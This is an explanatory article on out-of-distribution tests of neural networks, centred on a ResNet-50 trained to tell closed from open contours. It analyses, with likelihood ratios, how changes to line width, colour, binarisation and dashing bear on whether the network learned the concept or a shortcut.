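# Out-of-distribution tests as evidence that a neural network has learned a concept: line width, colour, binarisation and dashing

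## What the tests ask and how a result counts as evidence

An out-of-distribution test measures how well a trained neural network performs on images produced by a different procedure from its training images. Researchers run such tests when a high score on images like the training images doesn't show what the network has learned. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an answer using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the answers agree with the labels on a large set of example images. Training doesn't give the network the reason a label is correct, so the network can learn any regularity in the examples that yields the right labels.

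Suppose a network is trained to sort line drawings into those with a closed contour, a line that returns to its starting point and encloses an area, and those with an open contour, which leaves a gap. After training, it classifies almost every new drawing correctly. It may have learned the rule itself, so that its answer depends on whether the line closes. Or it may have learned something that merely accompanies the right answer in these drawings. For example, the open contours might have loose ends of a kind that appears nowhere else in the image, or the closed ones might contain slightly more ink. The *concept* is the rule that defines the right answer whatever the drawing style. A *cue* is an image feature that goes with the right answer in the training images but does not define it, and a network that relies on a cue has taken a *shortcut*. There is reason to suspect a shortcut in a network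 that Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained on this task in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. It got 99.95% of new drawings right, but fell almost to guessing when the lines had another width or colour.

### The networks and their training

Most networks in this field are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network passes small filters across the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses over increasingly large areas. A common example is ResNet-50, which has about 23 million weights. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses self-attention, which lets the description of each patch draw directly on those of all the others. A common example is ViT-B/16, which has about 86 million weights. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023)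 suggest in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* that self-attention may help where the answer depends on how distant parts of an image relate. However, neither design forces a network to use the concept.

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from a large, general collection of images, such as ImageNet, whose photographs are labelled by category (for example, "barn owl"). CLIP, another pre-training method, trains a network to match images with their captions. In fine-tuning, researchers replace the last layer with one that outputs the answers for the new task, "closed" or "open", and continue training on that task. Pre-training determines which image features the network already extracts when fine-tuning begins.

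Then the researchers freeze the network, so its weights no longer change. If training continued during the test, the network could learn a new cue from the test images, and a good score would show only that it adapts quickly. An *in-distribution test* uses new images made by the same procedure as the training images, while an out-of-distribution test changes that procedure. A *variant* is a set of test images that differs from the training images in a stated property, such as thicker lines, and a *perturbation suite* is a collection of variants for one frozen network.

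### Why new images of the same kind do not settle the matter

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but it dropped to random guessing when location no longer matched the category. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. More images with the same arrangement could not have distinguished between these rules, because all three give the same answers on them.

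The same paper describes cases with more at stake, including a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. An in-distribution test would have missed this, as it missed the location rule, because the cue predicts the answer in the test images just as it did in training.

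A very high score on such a test does rule out weak cues as the sole basis of the network's answers. A network that relies only on a cue that predicts the answer in nine drawings out of ten, for example, cannot reach 99.95%. But the network could still be using a strong cue or a combination of weak ones, and a procedure that generates thousands of drawings from a few lines of code may well introduce some that no one intended.

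Well-chosen test images are, for now, a more practical way to check for a shortcut than looking inside the network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found shortcut learning spread over the whole network, so there was no single layer to inspect. The early layers mostly contributed to encoding the misleading feature and the deep layers mostly to forgetting the proper one. The paper also describes the mechanisms of shortcut learning as still poorly understood. Tartaglini and colleagues take out-of-distribution success to be much stronger evidence for an abstract rule than in-distribution success. That is generally right, but how much stronger the evidence is depends on what the new images change.

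### What a variant must keep and what it must change

A useful variant preserves the concept and the correct label, changes the suspected cue, and keeps the image legible to a system that uses the concept. Turning a drawing upside down keeps a closed contour closed, but it does not remove loose ends from an open one, so a network that relies on loose ends also passes. Making the lines too faint to distinguish from the background changes the cue but also destroys the evidence for the concept. Dashing is an awkward case because a dashed circle counts as closed only if small gaps are ignored, yet a gap is what makes a contour open.

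Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells the classic example from animal psychology. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, answered sums by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if the horse could not see the questioner's face. These changes left the sums and their answers the same and removed only the cue Hans had relied on, the questioner's facial expression.

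It does not always go so cleanly. Mitchell's essay also follows a dispute about infants. In experiments from 2007, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and they then reached for the helper. Scarf and colleagues noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top in the helping scenes only. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, the infants' preference followed the bounce. That looked like a shortcut. But in 2015 Hamlin, the first author of the original study, answered with experiments indicating that small differences in the new scenes might have kept infants from recognising that the climber had a goal at all. If so, the variant had damaged the concept as well as the cue, and the infants' choices said little about which of the two they had used before. (A replication in 37 laboratories, which appeared in 2024, found no significant preference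 for the helper.)

Geirhos and colleagues set partly different conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. They require a clear shift away from the training images, a well-defined intended solution, and a test on which most current models perform poorly. The last condition makes sense for someone choosing a benchmark with limited time. It is less helpful for judging what one network has learned, because networks that use the concept may also fail a variant that most networks fail.

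### The result as a likelihood ratio

How much a result counts depends on how probable it would be under each explanation. This is the ordinary principle of evidence in probability theory: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* presents it as judging hypotheses by how likely they make the evidence, with Bayes' theorem as the link. Write "concept" for the hypothesis that the network's answers follow the concept, and "cue" for the hypothesis that they follow some cue. The weight of a result is then the *likelihood ratio*

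P(result | concept) / P(result | cue).

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. An in-distribution test has a ratio near 1 for any strong cue, because both kinds of network would almost certainly pass.

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the ratio behaves. A network passes if it gets at least 90% correct on a variant where half the contours are closed and half are open, so guessing would give 50%. Suppose a network that uses the concept (a concept-user) passes with probability 0.95, and one that uses a cue (a cue-user) passes with probability 0.60, because the variant disturbs only some cues. A pass then favours the concept by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6 to 1. A failure has probability 0.05 for the concept-user and 0.40 for the cue-user, so it favours the cue by 8 to 1. The table adds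 three other invented variants.

| Variant (invented) | P(pass \| concept) | P(pass \| cue) | A pass favours the concept by | A failure favours the cue by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbs some cues | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| Disturbs nearly all cues | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| As hard for concept-users as for cue-users | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Disturbs nearly all cues, also hard for concept-users | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 to 1 | 2.25 to 1 |

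If a concept-user would pass with probability only 0.60, the same as a cue-user, neither a pass nor a failure is evidence either way. In the last row, a pass is good evidence for the concept, but a failure is weak evidence against it, however large the drop in accuracy. When interpreting a failure, P(pass | concept) needs the most careful estimate, and it is easy to set too high. People see at once that a thick circle is as closed as a thin one, but they have a lifetime's experience of lines in many widths and colours. A network may combine a sound rule for closure with early filters that have only ever had to detect thin black lines, so it could fail the test despite having the concept.

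Early studies in comparative psychology concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects, because they did badly when an experimenter moved a reward in a container, left it behind a screen and then showed the container empty. According to Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, later work found that the container had distracted the dogs, and studies with several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have the ability. In 2020 Firestone applied the underlying distinction between competence and performance to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is its use of that knowledge on one occasion. *Just aware enough* (2026) notes that constraints on performance can make a system fail a test even though it has the competence, and that a system can also pass without having it.

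A network that has learned the concept may still fail a test for a mundane reason, such as a badly placed *decision threshold*. In a two-way choice, the network outputs a number, which counts as "closed" below the threshold and "open" above it. Thicker lines might raise all the numbers, so that the network classifies nearly everything as "open" even though its outputs still separate the two groups perfectly. Researchers can rule out this explanation by choosing a new threshold for each variant without changing the weights. That raises P(pass | concept), so any remaining failure is stronger evidence that the network hasn't learned the concept.

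P(pass | cue) is an average over all the cues the network might be using, each weighted by its plausibility. A pass with thicker lines counts against a cue that depends on line thickness, but hardly at all against one that depends on loose ends. A network can also use the concept and a cue together, so an intermediate score, such as 75%, need not be evidence that it uses only one of them.

The calculation also needs starting odds. Geirhos and colleagues adapt Morgan's Canon, a maxim from animal psychology, and advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains its behaviour. This advice is more reasonable as a guide to the starting odds than as a fixed rule, which would make a network's success count for nothing as long as anyone could think of a cue. If the odds start at 4 to 1 for the cue, a pass on the first variant in the table raises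 the probability of the concept from 20% to about 28%. A pass on the second raises it to about 70%.

### Why similar variants do not add up

Suites contain many variants, and it is natural to want to multiply. Five passes at 1.6 to 1 would give odds of about 10 to 1 for the concept. The multiplication is valid only if the results are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that once one knows which kind of network it is, one result gives no further information about the next. For similar variants this is false. The second ratio has to take the first result into account:

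P(second result | first result, concept) / P(second result | first result, cue).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first variant doubles the line width and the second triples it. A cue-user that passes the first has a cue that survives thick lines, so it might pass the second with probability 0.95, compared with 0.99 for a concept-user. The second pass then contributes a ratio of only 1.04, and the two passes together give about 1.65 to 1, rather than the 2.5 to 1 we would get by treating them as independent. The error can be much larger with failures. Two independent failures at 8 to 1 for the cue would give 64 to 1. But if a concept-user failed the first test because its filters cannot handle thick lines, it will very probably fail the second for the same reason, and the pair gives little more than the original 8 to 1.

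Medical and forensic statisticians are familiar with the problem of tests whose results depend on each other. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes how, when two tests are positively dependent, the second detects a larger share of the true cases among people who were positive on the first than among those who were negative. *Honey authenticity*, on forensic reports about honey samples, describes a conservative remedy for strongly correlated findings, which is to count one of the two ratios and drop the other. This loses a little information, but it is hard to do better when nobody has measured the dependence between, say, a test with white lines and a test with thick ones.

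A further variant is worth running if it tests an explanation that the earlier variants left open. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach defends an account of this kind for scientific results in general. On this account, several ways of detecting a result are relevantly diverse if each helps distinguish the favoured hypothesis from a competitor that the others have not yet excluded. By that standard, ten widths of black line are closer to one test than to ten. Changing the colour after changing the width adds more, provided the two changes disturb the network in different ways, which depends on what each does to the pixels.

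## The closed-contour experiment and its fifteen variants

Funke and colleagues expected a neural network to do badly at telling closed contours from open ones. Closed outlines stand out to people even among many open lines. According to Gestalt psychology, the visual system groups separate elements into a single form. To decide whether a line closes, people probably rely on *contour integration*, joining separate line pieces into one perceived outline, which requires information from a large part of the image. Networks trained on photographs seem to process mainly local information, such as texture. The network nevertheless solved the task almost perfectly, so the researchers wanted to know whether it had used something like contour integration or a different method.

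### The drawings

Each image measures 256 by 256 pixels and shows black lines on a uniform grey background. One line is the main contour, which consists of three to nine straight segments and is either closed or open. The others are *flankers*, irrelevant lines that make the task harder. (For an earlier version of the task, which *Comparing the ability of humans and DNNs to recognise closed contours* describes, the laboratory also put random photographs behind the lines.)

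The preprint of the article, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception*, describes in its appendices how a program generates the contours. To draw a closed contour with *n* segments, the program picks *n* random directions from a centre point and a random distance of up to 128 pixels along each, and connects the points. For an open contour, it picks two points 20 to 50 pixels apart along one of the directions and does not connect them to each other. The open contour therefore also has *n* segments, but with a gap between its two ends. The program discards any shape in which a corner comes within 10 pixels of a segment it is not part of.

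It then adds 10 to 25 flankers. Each has one or two segments, between 32 and 64 pixels long, and is at least 10 pixels from the other lines. If a flanker has two segments, they are equally long and meet at an angle of at least 45 degrees.

The program draws the lines 10 pixels wide in an image about four times the final size in each direction, then shrinks it. This makes the lines about 2.5 pixels wide and softens their edges, because shrinking blends black with grey at the borders to produce intermediate grey pixels.

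The researchers tried to keep statistical cues out of the images by generating them in pairs. The two images in a pair have the same flankers and almost the same main contour, closed in one and open in the other. The network received only one image of each pair during training, but both during testing. This design makes some simple cues useless. For example, an open contour adds two loose ends, but the flankers contribute between 20 and 50. If every number of flankers from 10 to 25 is equally common, a network that counted only loose ends could classify at most about 53% of the images correctly.

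Pairing cannot remove every cue, since the two versions have to differ somewhere. For example, the ends of an open contour may look different from the ends of a flanker. A network restricted to small patches of the image reached almost 90% accuracy by using such local differences.

### The training

Funke and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, with a decision threshold of zero. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 14,000 images for ten epochs in batches of 64, which took about 2,200 updates.

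Before each image entered the network, the researchers scaled it to a standard mean and standard deviation and flipped it at random, horizontally and vertically. They made no other random changes, so every line in the training images had the same width, colour and soft edges, and training did not penalise a rule that worked only for such lines.

The network's 99.95% on new images made by the same procedure amounts to about three errors in 5,600.

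### The results on the fifteen variants

The researchers then froze the network and tested it on fifteen variants, each with 5,600 images. Nine variants keep the straight segments of the training images. The other six replace them with curves, which a program draws by starting from a circle and letting its radius *r* change with the direction φ:

r(φ) = r_c + A₁ sin(f₁(φ + θ₁)) + A₂ sin(f₂(φ + θ₂)).

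Here r_c is the radius of the original circle. The two sine waves add bulges and dents. Their heights (A) and starting points (θ) are random, and their frequencies (f) are whole numbers from 1 to 6. Because the frequencies are whole numbers, both waves return to their starting values after a full turn, so the line always meets itself. To open the contour, the program removes a sixth of the turn.

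Funke and colleagues plot the accuracies and describe them in words. The table follows their description and uses the journal article's numbering.

| Number | How the images differ from the training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Curved contour, 100 pixels across, no flankers | High |
| 2 | Curved contour, with a dashed closed contour as a flanker | High |
| 3 | Curved contour, 50 pixels across, no flankers | High |
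| 4 | No flankers | High |
| 5 | More segments in the main contour | High |
| 6 | Two-segment flankers have one long and one short segment | High |
| 7 | Curved contour, with one to four open curved contours as flankers | High |
| 8 | Curved contour, 150 pixels across, no flankers | Moderately reduced |
| 9 | Binarised lines, without the intermediate grey pixels | Reduced |
| 10, 13, 14 | Three variants with other line widths | Near chance |
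| 11 | White lines | Near chance |
| 12 | A white line between two black ones | Near chance |
| 15 | Dashed curved contour, no flankers | Near chance |

In *Challenges of Comparing Human and Machine Perception* (The Gradient, 2020), Borowski and Funke describe first making changes such as adding segments or bending the lines, and being surprised that the network still did well. They write that they could have concluded from those results alone that networks can learn closedness as an abstract concept. Accuracy fell to almost 50% only when they varied the colour and thickness of the lines.

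The seven high scores are some evidence that the network has learned the concept. The curved variants also remove the flankers or replace them with another kind, so a cue that depended on straight segments, corners or the usual flankers should have failed on them.

Variant 7 is probably the most informative of the seven. It adds one to four open contours, drawn in the same way as the main contour. Every image now contains at least one curved outline with a gap, so the presence of a gap no longer predicts the answer. Counting the gaps doesn't help much. If images with one, two, three and four added contours are equally common, a closed image contains one to four open contours and an open image contains two to five, so a network that only counted them would score at most 62.5%. To do well, a network has to respond to the one complete outline, or to something that accompanies completeness even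 in these images.

The reduced score on variant 8 may be due to the width of the gap rather than the size of the contours. The training images already included contours this large, because their corners could lie up to 128 pixels from the centre. Removing a sixth of a circle leaves a gap as wide as the radius, so before the bulges are added, the gap is 25 pixels wide in the smallest curved contours, 50 in the middle ones and 75 in the largest. The gaps in training ranged from 20 to 50 pixels. A wider gap should make an open contour easier to recognise for a network that uses the concept, so if the gap caused the drop, the drop is some evidence that the network relies on a cue instead. This is a conjecture, because contour size and gap size change together across these variants.

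Binarisation changes only the pixels at the edges of the lines, without moving any line or opening any gap. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that the network's output depends partly on edge shading, which has nothing to do with closure.

The six variants near chance all change how the line looks, but they are less varied than their number suggests. Three differ from each other only in width. Variant 12 is classed as a colour change, but it also changes the width, because its three parallel lines, each 1.5 pixels wide, add up to 4.5 pixels. Only variant 11 changes the colour alone. Variant 15 combines dashes with curves and the absence of flankers, but the network did well on solid curved contours without flankers, so the dashes very likely caused the failure.

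The dashed variants also treat dashed outlines inconsistently. In variant 15, a dashed outline counts as closed if it has no larger gap. In variant 2, every image contains a dashed closed outline as a flanker, and the correct answer depends only on the solid contour. Either contour can appear in any corner, so position does not show which is the main one. Someone who applied the rule of variant 15 to variant 2, and asked whether the image contains a closed contour, would answer "closed" every time and get half the images right. A system that always treated dashes as breaks in a contour would pass variant 2 and fail variant 15, as the network did. The failure on variant 15 is therefore only weak evidence that the network has not learned the concept.

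The network handled nearly every change in the shape and arrangement of the lines, but almost no change in their appearance. It may have learned a cue that works only on thin black lines, or it may have learned a sound rule but have early filters that are too specialised. The share of variants passed, seven out of fifteen, does not show which explanation is right, because it depends on the choice of variants. It would have been lower with five line widths instead of three, and higher with a few more curved shapes.

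### Choosing the decision threshold

Funke and colleagues took care to exclude a badly placed decision threshold as the cause of the scores near 50%. If *z* is the network's output, *t* is the threshold and half of the images are closed, then

accuracy(t) = ½ [P(z < t | closed) + P(z > t | open)].

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that a threshold of t = 0 works well for thin black lines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closed images give outputs around −4 and open images outputs around +4, with a spread of about 1 in each group. If thicker lines add 6 to every output, closed images give about +2 and open images about +10. With the threshold still at 0, the network scores about 50%, while a threshold of 6 would bring it close to 100%.

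For each variant, the researchers tested 100 thresholds across the range that contained 95% of the network's outputs and kept the most accurate one. Even with the best threshold, the network stayed near chance on the other widths and colours, so a uniform shift in its outputs cannot explain those failures.

The researchers chose each threshold on the same images they used to compute the score. Apart from small losses due to the spacing of the candidate thresholds, this can only raise the score, because the chosen threshold partly fits chance variation in those images. The gain is small with so many images. For a network whose outputs carry no information about closure, the best accuracy exceeds 50% by half the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of the outputs for closed and open images. This difference is the statistic in a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which has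 a well-known distribution. With 2,800 independent images of each kind, such a network would score about 50.8% on average and exceed 51.6% only one time in twenty.

Ordinary sampling error is of a similar size. At a fixed threshold, the standard error of an accuracy of 50% is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5,600) ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7 percentage points. The pairing of the images probably makes it smaller still. If the network gives the same answer to both images in a pair, exactly one answer is correct, so such pairs contribute 50% with no variation at all. A score of 53% on some variant would therefore be better than guessing, though much too low to suggest that the network can judge closure in those images.

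The upward bias makes the failures more convincing, since they occurred in spite of it, and the passes less convincing. A high score with a new threshold means that the outputs for closed and open images differ, but the network may not have classified the images correctly with its original threshold of 0. Choosing a new threshold is fair when testing what the network has learned, but too generous when judging whether it would work on unlabelled images, because finding the best threshold requires labels.

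A new threshold also cannot correct for reversed outputs, where closed images give high values and open images low ones. The white lines of variant 11, which are lighter than the background instead of darker, might cause such a reversal. The network would then still distinguish the two groups, but no threshold would lift its score above about 50%, because high outputs would still count as "open". The area under the ROC curve would reveal the reversal. It is the probability that a randomly chosen open image has a higher output than a randomly chosen closed one, so 0.5 means no information and 0 means a perfect but reversed separation.

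The shift might also differ from image to image. For instance, thick lines might add more to the output when there are 25 flankers than when there are 10, and then no single threshold would suit all the images. Both images in a pair have the same flankers, so one can check whether the open image has the higher output, and any shift they share will cancel out. If accuracy stayed near 50% on this measure too, the failure would be stronger evidence that the network had not learned the concept.

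### The test with human observers

The claim that the network works differently from people also needs human data. In the preprint's experiment with human observers, each trial showed one closed and one open image in succession, and the observer had to say which contained the closed contour. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, with a blank screen for 300 milliseconds in between, and the observer had 1.2 seconds to respond. The two images never came from the same pair, so they could also differ in their flankers and number of segments.

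Observers got 88.39% right with black lines, with a standard error of 2.96 percentage points, and 90.52% with white lines, with a standard error of 1.58. The difference of about two points is small relative to these errors, so there is no sign that either colour was harder. The text of the preprint gives 19 observers, 4 men and 15 women, while a figure caption gives 20. The breakdown by sex supports 19, and the discrepancy hardly affects the result.

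On black lines, the network's 99.95% was well above the human score of 88.39%, but the two are hard to compare directly because the test conditions differed. People saw each image only briefly, but they chose between two images, which is easier than classifying one. In the simplest model from signal detection theory, closed and open images produce normally distributed impressions with the same spread and with means *d* standard deviations apart. The expected accuracy is Φ(d/√2) for a choice between two images and Φ(d/2) for a single image, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this conversion, the human score corresponds to about 80% on single images.

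Comparing accuracy on white lines with accuracy on black ones is more informative. People did equally well on both, while the network fell from near perfection to near chance. Even here the procedure favoured people, who did 48 practice trials when they first encountered a new line colour and received feedback after every trial. The network was frozen and had no training on white lines. The 48 trials are very unlikely to have taught adults to see closure in white lines, but strictly speaking, people were not tested without further training.

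Funke and colleagues report human scores for only one of the fifteen variants, the one with white lines. For the other fourteen they assumed that people would do well, so the comparison is between the network's measured scores and expected human ones. This assumption is reasonable for contours without flankers or with moderately thicker lines. It is less safe for variant 2, where an observer who saw the dashed outline as closed would need to be told to ignore it. It is also unclear how well people would do with dashed contours shown for only 100 milliseconds.

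### How strong a conclusion the researchers drew

The researchers became more cautious between 2019 and 2021, though not uniformly. Borowski, Funke and colleagues published the conference paper *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception* in 2019, and the later preprint has the same title. In the conference paper, they described the good results on curved lines and unusual flankers, then wrote flatly that "our model did not learn this concept".

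They gave two reasons. The network failed on other line colours and thicknesses, and they could reverse its answer by changing pixel brightness so slightly that people could barely see any difference. Researchers call such altered images *adversarial examples*. If the network used the same features as people, the argument goes, an image altered enough to change its answer should also look different to people.

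The second reason, the network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, adds little on the question of closure. Networks trained on many kinds of task are vulnerable to them, and a network with a sound rule for closure probably would be too. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, because the result is about as probable if the network learned the concept as if it learned a cue. The vulnerability is better evidence for the broader claim that the network does not process images as people do.

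The 2021 journal article gives a strong and a weak version of the conclusion. In the caption to the main figure, Funke and colleagues still write that the poor results show that the model "did *not* learn the concept of closedness". In the text, they write only that the failures suggest the network solves the task differently from humans, and add that it is "equally difficult to prove that the model does not understand the concept". They support this with Firestone's distinction between competence and performance.

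The text is closer than the caption to what the experiment supports. The caption is correct if learning the concept means being able to judge closure in any drawing style, which the network clearly could not do. But the caption can also mean that the network used some statistical cue even for thin black lines, and the fifteen variants do not establish that. The network failed only on kinds of line that were absent from the fine-tuning images, and its results for thin black lines, especially on variant 7, fit a rule for closure rather well.

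## What line width, colour, binarisation and dashing change in the image

The failures on new kinds of line may or may not be evidence against the network having learned a rule for closure, depending on what each change did to the pixels. A person sees a thicker or lighter line as the same drawing made with another pen, but the network receives 65,536 brightness values, and thousands of them change. The first layer of ResNet-50 applies 64 learned filters to neighbourhoods of 7 by 7 pixels, centred on every second pixel. All later layers work from that output, so a change that disrupts it can make the network fail as easily when it has learned a sound rule as when it relies on a cue.

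### Line width

A line in the training images is about 2.5 pixels wide, so one first-layer filter spans its whole cross-section, with background on both sides. A line twice as wide leaves only about a pixel of background on each side, and a line three times as wide no longer fits inside the filter. A filter that responds to thin dark bars will respond weakly in the middle of such a line, while filters for single edges respond along its two borders. Thickening a line also changes each end from a small dark tip to a short edge with a corner on each side.

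Thickening the lines disturbs any cue that depends on what line ends look like close up. It also disturbs a rule for closure, because the network must still detect where the line runs and where it stops. It has much less effect on a cue such as the total amount of ink. Doubling the width roughly doubles the ink in both closed and open images, so a network that measured ink would separate them about as well as before, given a new decision threshold.

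Width also changes the brightness statistics of the whole image. By a rough count from the published line lengths, lines cover about 6% of a training image. Write *p* for this share and *c* for the difference in brightness between line and background. If we ignore the soft edges, black lines lower the mean brightness by *pc*, and the standard deviation is

c√(p(1 − p)).

On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the background is 118, so *c* is also 118. Doubling the line width raises *p* to about 12%, which lowers the mean from about 111 to 104 and raises the standard deviation from about 28 to 38.

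Whether the changes in mean and spread reach the network depends on how the researchers prepared the images. Funke and colleagues write that they gave all images the same mean and standard deviation. Taken literally, this means they rescaled each image separately, which would remove those changes. It would also make thick lines fainter, because the difference between line and background becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of pixels on the line. This difference falls from about 4.2 to 3.1 when the width doubles. The wording could also describe the common practice of subtracting one constant from every image and dividing by another, which would pass the changes in mean and spread on to the network.

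Neither side effect is likely to be the main cause of the failure. Removing the flankers shifts the same statistics far in the opposite direction. A curved contour 100 pixels across covers only about 1.2% of the image, so separate rescaling would raise the difference between line and background to about 9. The network still did well on these contours. It might tolerate stronger contrast better than weaker, but the filters' local responses are a more plausible explanation.

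The correct label is clear at moderate line widths. The drawing program keeps the centres of neighbouring lines at least 10 pixels apart, so 5-pixel-wide lines have at least 5 pixels of background between them. At a width of 10 pixels, neighbouring lines can touch, and a flanker might merge with the main contour. The gap in an open contour is less likely to close, because its ends are at least 20 pixels apart. The preprint's text doesn't give the three widths that Funke and colleagues tested, so it is unclear how far they went beyond the training width.

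### Colour

Changing the lines from black to white keeps their positions but reverses their contrast with the background. If the researchers rescaled each image separately, the white-line image is the exact negative of the black-line image. If they rescaled all images with the same constants, the white lines also have about 16% more contrast, because white is 137 grey levels above the background and black is 118 below it.

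A filter that responds strongly and positively to a dark line gives a roughly opposite response to a white one. The network sets negative responses to zero, so this filter outputs zero for the white line, and filters with the opposite pattern respond instead. A network pre-trained on photographs very probably has filters of both kinds, since photographs contain light objects on dark backgrounds as well as dark objects on light ones. But every line in fine-tuning was black, so nothing trained the later layers to treat the two sets of responses as equivalent.

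Drawing the lines in white doesn't change the correct label, and people did as well with white lines as with black ones. But it alters both the filter responses that the network could use to compute closure and those that would reveal a loose end, a corner or any other local cue. A network with a sound rule for closure might therefore fail about as often as one that relies on a local cue, which would make the likelihood ratio of a failure close to 1. A pass would also be weak evidence, because a cue could survive the change if the early layers responded alike to dark and light lines. The white-line variant is a better test of whether the network can handle reversed contrast than of whether it has learned closure.

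The variant with a white line between two black ones is harder still to interpret. It has four edges instead of an ordinary line's two: grey to black, black to white, white to black and black to grey. Each of the three bands is 1.5 pixels wide, so few pixels lie entirely within one band, and the first layer, which samples every second pixel, may not register the bands reliably. Any filter that averages across the whole line gets a weak signal because black and white partly cancel. Summed across its width, this line is only about half as dark, relative to the background, as the training line.

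If the black bands continue around the ends of the white line, they form a closed outline around an open contour, which may make the label "open" questionable. People would probably still see one white line with black edges and a gap, but a network that traced only the black pixels would find a closed loop.

### Binarisation

At this line width, removing the intermediate grey pixels affects a large share of the line. A vertical line 2.5 pixels wide, placed at random on the pixel grid, touches three or four pixels in each row and only partly covers two of them. With simple averaging, more than half of the line's pixels are therefore intermediate on average, and binarisation changes all of these to black or background grey.

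When a line 2.5 pixels wide is binarised, its width becomes a whole number of pixels that depends on its position. If pixels at least half covered become black, the line is two or three pixels wide. If every pixel the line touches becomes black, it is three or four pixels wide, on average about 40% wider than before. The cut-off therefore determines whether binarisation also changes the average line width.

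Binarisation turns slanted lines into staircases. A line that rises one pixel for every five across gets a step every five pixels, with small corners at each step. This could mask a cue based on the sharp corners at a line's end, since similar corners now appear along the whole line. It could equally disrupt a filter that a sound rule uses to follow a smooth line.

This variant is the least likely to change the correct label. Borders move by less than a pixel, which can't open or close a 20-pixel gap, and people would barely notice the difference at a normal viewing distance. A failure therefore can't be due to ambiguity about the concept, but it could still come from filters that have adapted to one drawing program's soft edges. The network's score fell but not to chance level, so some of its method probably survived.

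### Dashing

Changing a line's width or colour, or binarising the image, alters how the line looks but not whether it is continuous. Dashing breaks the line and so removes the continuity that the task is about.

Funke and colleagues made the dashed contours by removing 20 evenly spaced pieces from a curved contour, each covering an angle of π/20, or 9 degrees. Together the gaps cover 20 × π/20 = π, half of the full turn, so each dash also covers 9 degrees. An open contour has an additional opening of π/3, or 60 degrees. On a circle of radius *r*, the lengths along the line are

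dash gap = πr/20 and opening = πr/3.

For radii between 25 and 50 pixels, each dash gap is about 4 to 8 pixels long and the opening is about 26 to 52 pixels long. The opening is always 6⅔ times as long as a dash gap. It usually merges with part of a neighbouring gap, so the empty stretch covers 60 to 69 degrees. The table compares the four kinds of contour, using figures derived from the published angles.

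| Contour | Separate pieces | Loose ends | Longest break | Share of the full line that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, closed | 1 | 0 | None | 100% |
| Solid, open | 1 | 2 | 60° | 83% |
| Dashed, closed | 20 | 40 | 9° | 50% |
| Dashed, open | 17 or 18 | 34 or 36 | 60° to 69° | About 42% |

The opening is easy to tell from the dash gaps by its length. But dashing reverses the relation between closure and loose ends, so that the closed contour has more loose ends than the open one. A network that rated contours as more open the more loose ends they had would therefore rank the dashed contours the wrong way round, and no new threshold could correct this. The same network could still handle a dashed flanker, which adds 40 loose ends to every image. However, the tested network's success with open contours as flankers already shows that it doesn't rely only on counting loose ends.

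The larger difficulty is that the training images never showed how to treat a short gap. Every break in a training contour was between 20 and 50 pixels wide, and every separate line was at least 10 pixels from its neighbours. The rules "any break makes the contour open" and "only a long break makes it open" therefore both fit all of the images. A network that had learned the first rule would answer "open" for every dashed contour and score 50%, with its outputs for both groups equally far on the open side. It would still have learned a reasonable definition of closure, arguably the more literal one.

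The first rule would also explain why the network passed when the dashed outline was only a flanker. This is an inference from the published design, not a finding of Funke and colleagues, and nobody has shown that the network used this rule.

Dashes cause less trouble when the task is to recognise an object. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026), a toolbox of image sets for testing neural networks on 30 findings from psychology, includes line drawings of objects converted into dots or short segments. A dotted drawing of an aeroplane is still a drawing of an aeroplane, so the change can be a fair variant for testing object recognition even though it is disputable for testing closure.

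### Designing variants that are easier to interpret

Increasing the line width gradually would be more informative than making one large change. Adding one pixel to the line on the large drawing canvas makes the final line only a quarter of a pixel wider, so researchers could raise the width from 2.5 to 2.75 pixels, then to 3 and beyond, and plot the accuracy at each step. A collapse in accuracy at 3 pixels would suggest that the network is extremely specialised in one kind of line, whereas a collapse at 10 pixels might only mean that neighbouring lines had begun to touch.

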